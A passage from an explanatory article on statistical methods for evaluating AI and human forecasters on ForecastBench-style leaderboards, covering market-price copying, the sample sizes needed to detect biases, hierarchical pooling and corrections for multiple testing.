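Forecasters on the main leaderboard see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. The mean bias and calibration of such forecasts mostly come from the market, so an evaluator who splits the score into parts learns little about the model.

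Dominus calculated that copying the price would have earned an index of 70.9 in August 2026. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to submit the price unchanged. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.7 points more than a copier would have. Dominus recommends showing the copier's score on the leaderboard. Dominus also notes that the institute had itself disclosed the advantage of seeing the price and publishes a ranking without the models that saw it.

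A forecaster that scores above the copier has improved on the price, but one that scores below it may still have had useful information and scored worse because of a bias. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, tests for such information by combining each model's forecasts with the price. Over 25 rounds, adding a model's forecast typically raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. The gain was about 9% for superforecasters, though only one round of human forecasts was available. Systems that do their own research did slightly better than other models, but according to the paper, that result is fragile.

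The same paper proves that subtracting the market's score can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because each forecaster's score changes by the same amount. The adjustment makes the zero point meaningful, but it doesn't reward independent information more than the Brier score does.

### How many questions does it take to detect a bias?

An evaluator can download the forecasts and measure mean bias separately for each cell, meaning a combination such as "truces, six months ahead". Each cell then needs enough questions. If the true probabilities are near 50%, the standard error of the mean bias over n independent questions is 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs the bias to be 2.8 standard errors, so

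n = 2.8² × 0.25 / bias² = 1.96 / bias²

Detecting a bias of 10 percentage points therefore takes about 196 questions per cell, and detecting a 5-point bias takes about 784. Outcomes vary less when events are unlikely or nearly certain, so about 71 questions per cell are enough to detect a 10-point bias when true probabilities are near 10% or 90%.

Correlated outcomes raise the number of questions needed. If questions come in groups of m that depend on the same events, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten share prices with a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the 196 questions become 549.

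By this standard, the evaluator could detect only large biases from the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions. The market's Brier score on them was 0.10, which is roughly the variance of the outcomes if the market was calibrated. The smallest bias the evaluator could reliably detect is then about 12 points, even if all 57 questions are independent.

### Which cells can a benchmark afford?

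Three classes of outcome, four horizons and two directions of wording ("holds" and "ends") make 24 cells. At 196 questions per cell, a leaderboard would need 4,704 questions. One ForecastBench round has 250 dataset questions, enough for one cell.

Separating horizons requires the fewest extra questions, because the evaluator can score the same question at several dates. With four dates per question, the 24 cells need only 1,176 questions, or about five rounds. But the results at different horizons are correlated, and the evaluator still has to wait for the last date.

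The effect of wording is easy to test too. OptimismBench's check, whether the probabilities given to opposite outcomes add up to more than 100%, would also detect a pull towards "yes" in questions about truces. If the sum typically varies by 10 points from one truce to another, about 31 truces are enough to detect an average excess of 5 points, without waiting for outcomes. Detecting a bias towards persistence still takes the full number of resolved questions.

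Outcome classes are the cells that need the most questions, since each class needs its own, but testing them separately can reduce the total. For the forecaster who assumes six months for everything, reaching 80% power at the six-month horizon takes about 24 questions on truces and 38 on governments if the evaluator tests them separately, but about 3,400 if they are pooled. An evaluator with few questions should therefore separate fast outcomes from slow ones before dividing questions by topic.

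### Pooling information across cells

When cells are small, a hierarchical model can combine them. It assumes that the true biases vary around a common average and moves each cell's estimate towards that average, moving the noisiest estimates furthest. If the true biases have a standard deviation of τ and a cell's estimate has a standard error of s, the cell's own data get a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²)

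For example, 50 questions near 50% give a standard error of 7.1 points. If τ is 5 points, the weight is one-third. If the average bias in the test is +3 points, a cell with a measured bias of +15 then gets an estimate of +7.

This reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a shared-rate error. Truces and governments have opposite biases, and a model that assumes a small τ would pull both estimates towards zero. The model can estimate τ from the data, but not reliably from two or three classes. It is safer to pool across neighbouring horizons within a class, where the bias should change gradually, and to keep fast and slow classes apart.

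### Finding a bias by testing many cells

An evaluator who tests 24 cells at the 5% level has a 71% chance of finding at least one statistically significant bias in a perfect forecaster, if the cells are independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cell then needs about 384 questions, instead of 196, to keep an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias.

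Leaderboards have the same problem, with forecasters in place of cells. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected some AI system to pass the human benchmark by chance after enough attempts. Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries differed from the market. After a correction that limits the share of false discoveries to 5%, 442 were worse than the market and none were better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast were better, and chance alone would have produced about two such results.

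Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for the superforecasters and Cassi are still worth reporting because other people had named both before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for ranking so high on largely the same questions. A fairer test would use only that system's forecasts from later rounds. Evaluators can do the same with cells, using one set of rounds to look for biases and later rounds to test the few they find.
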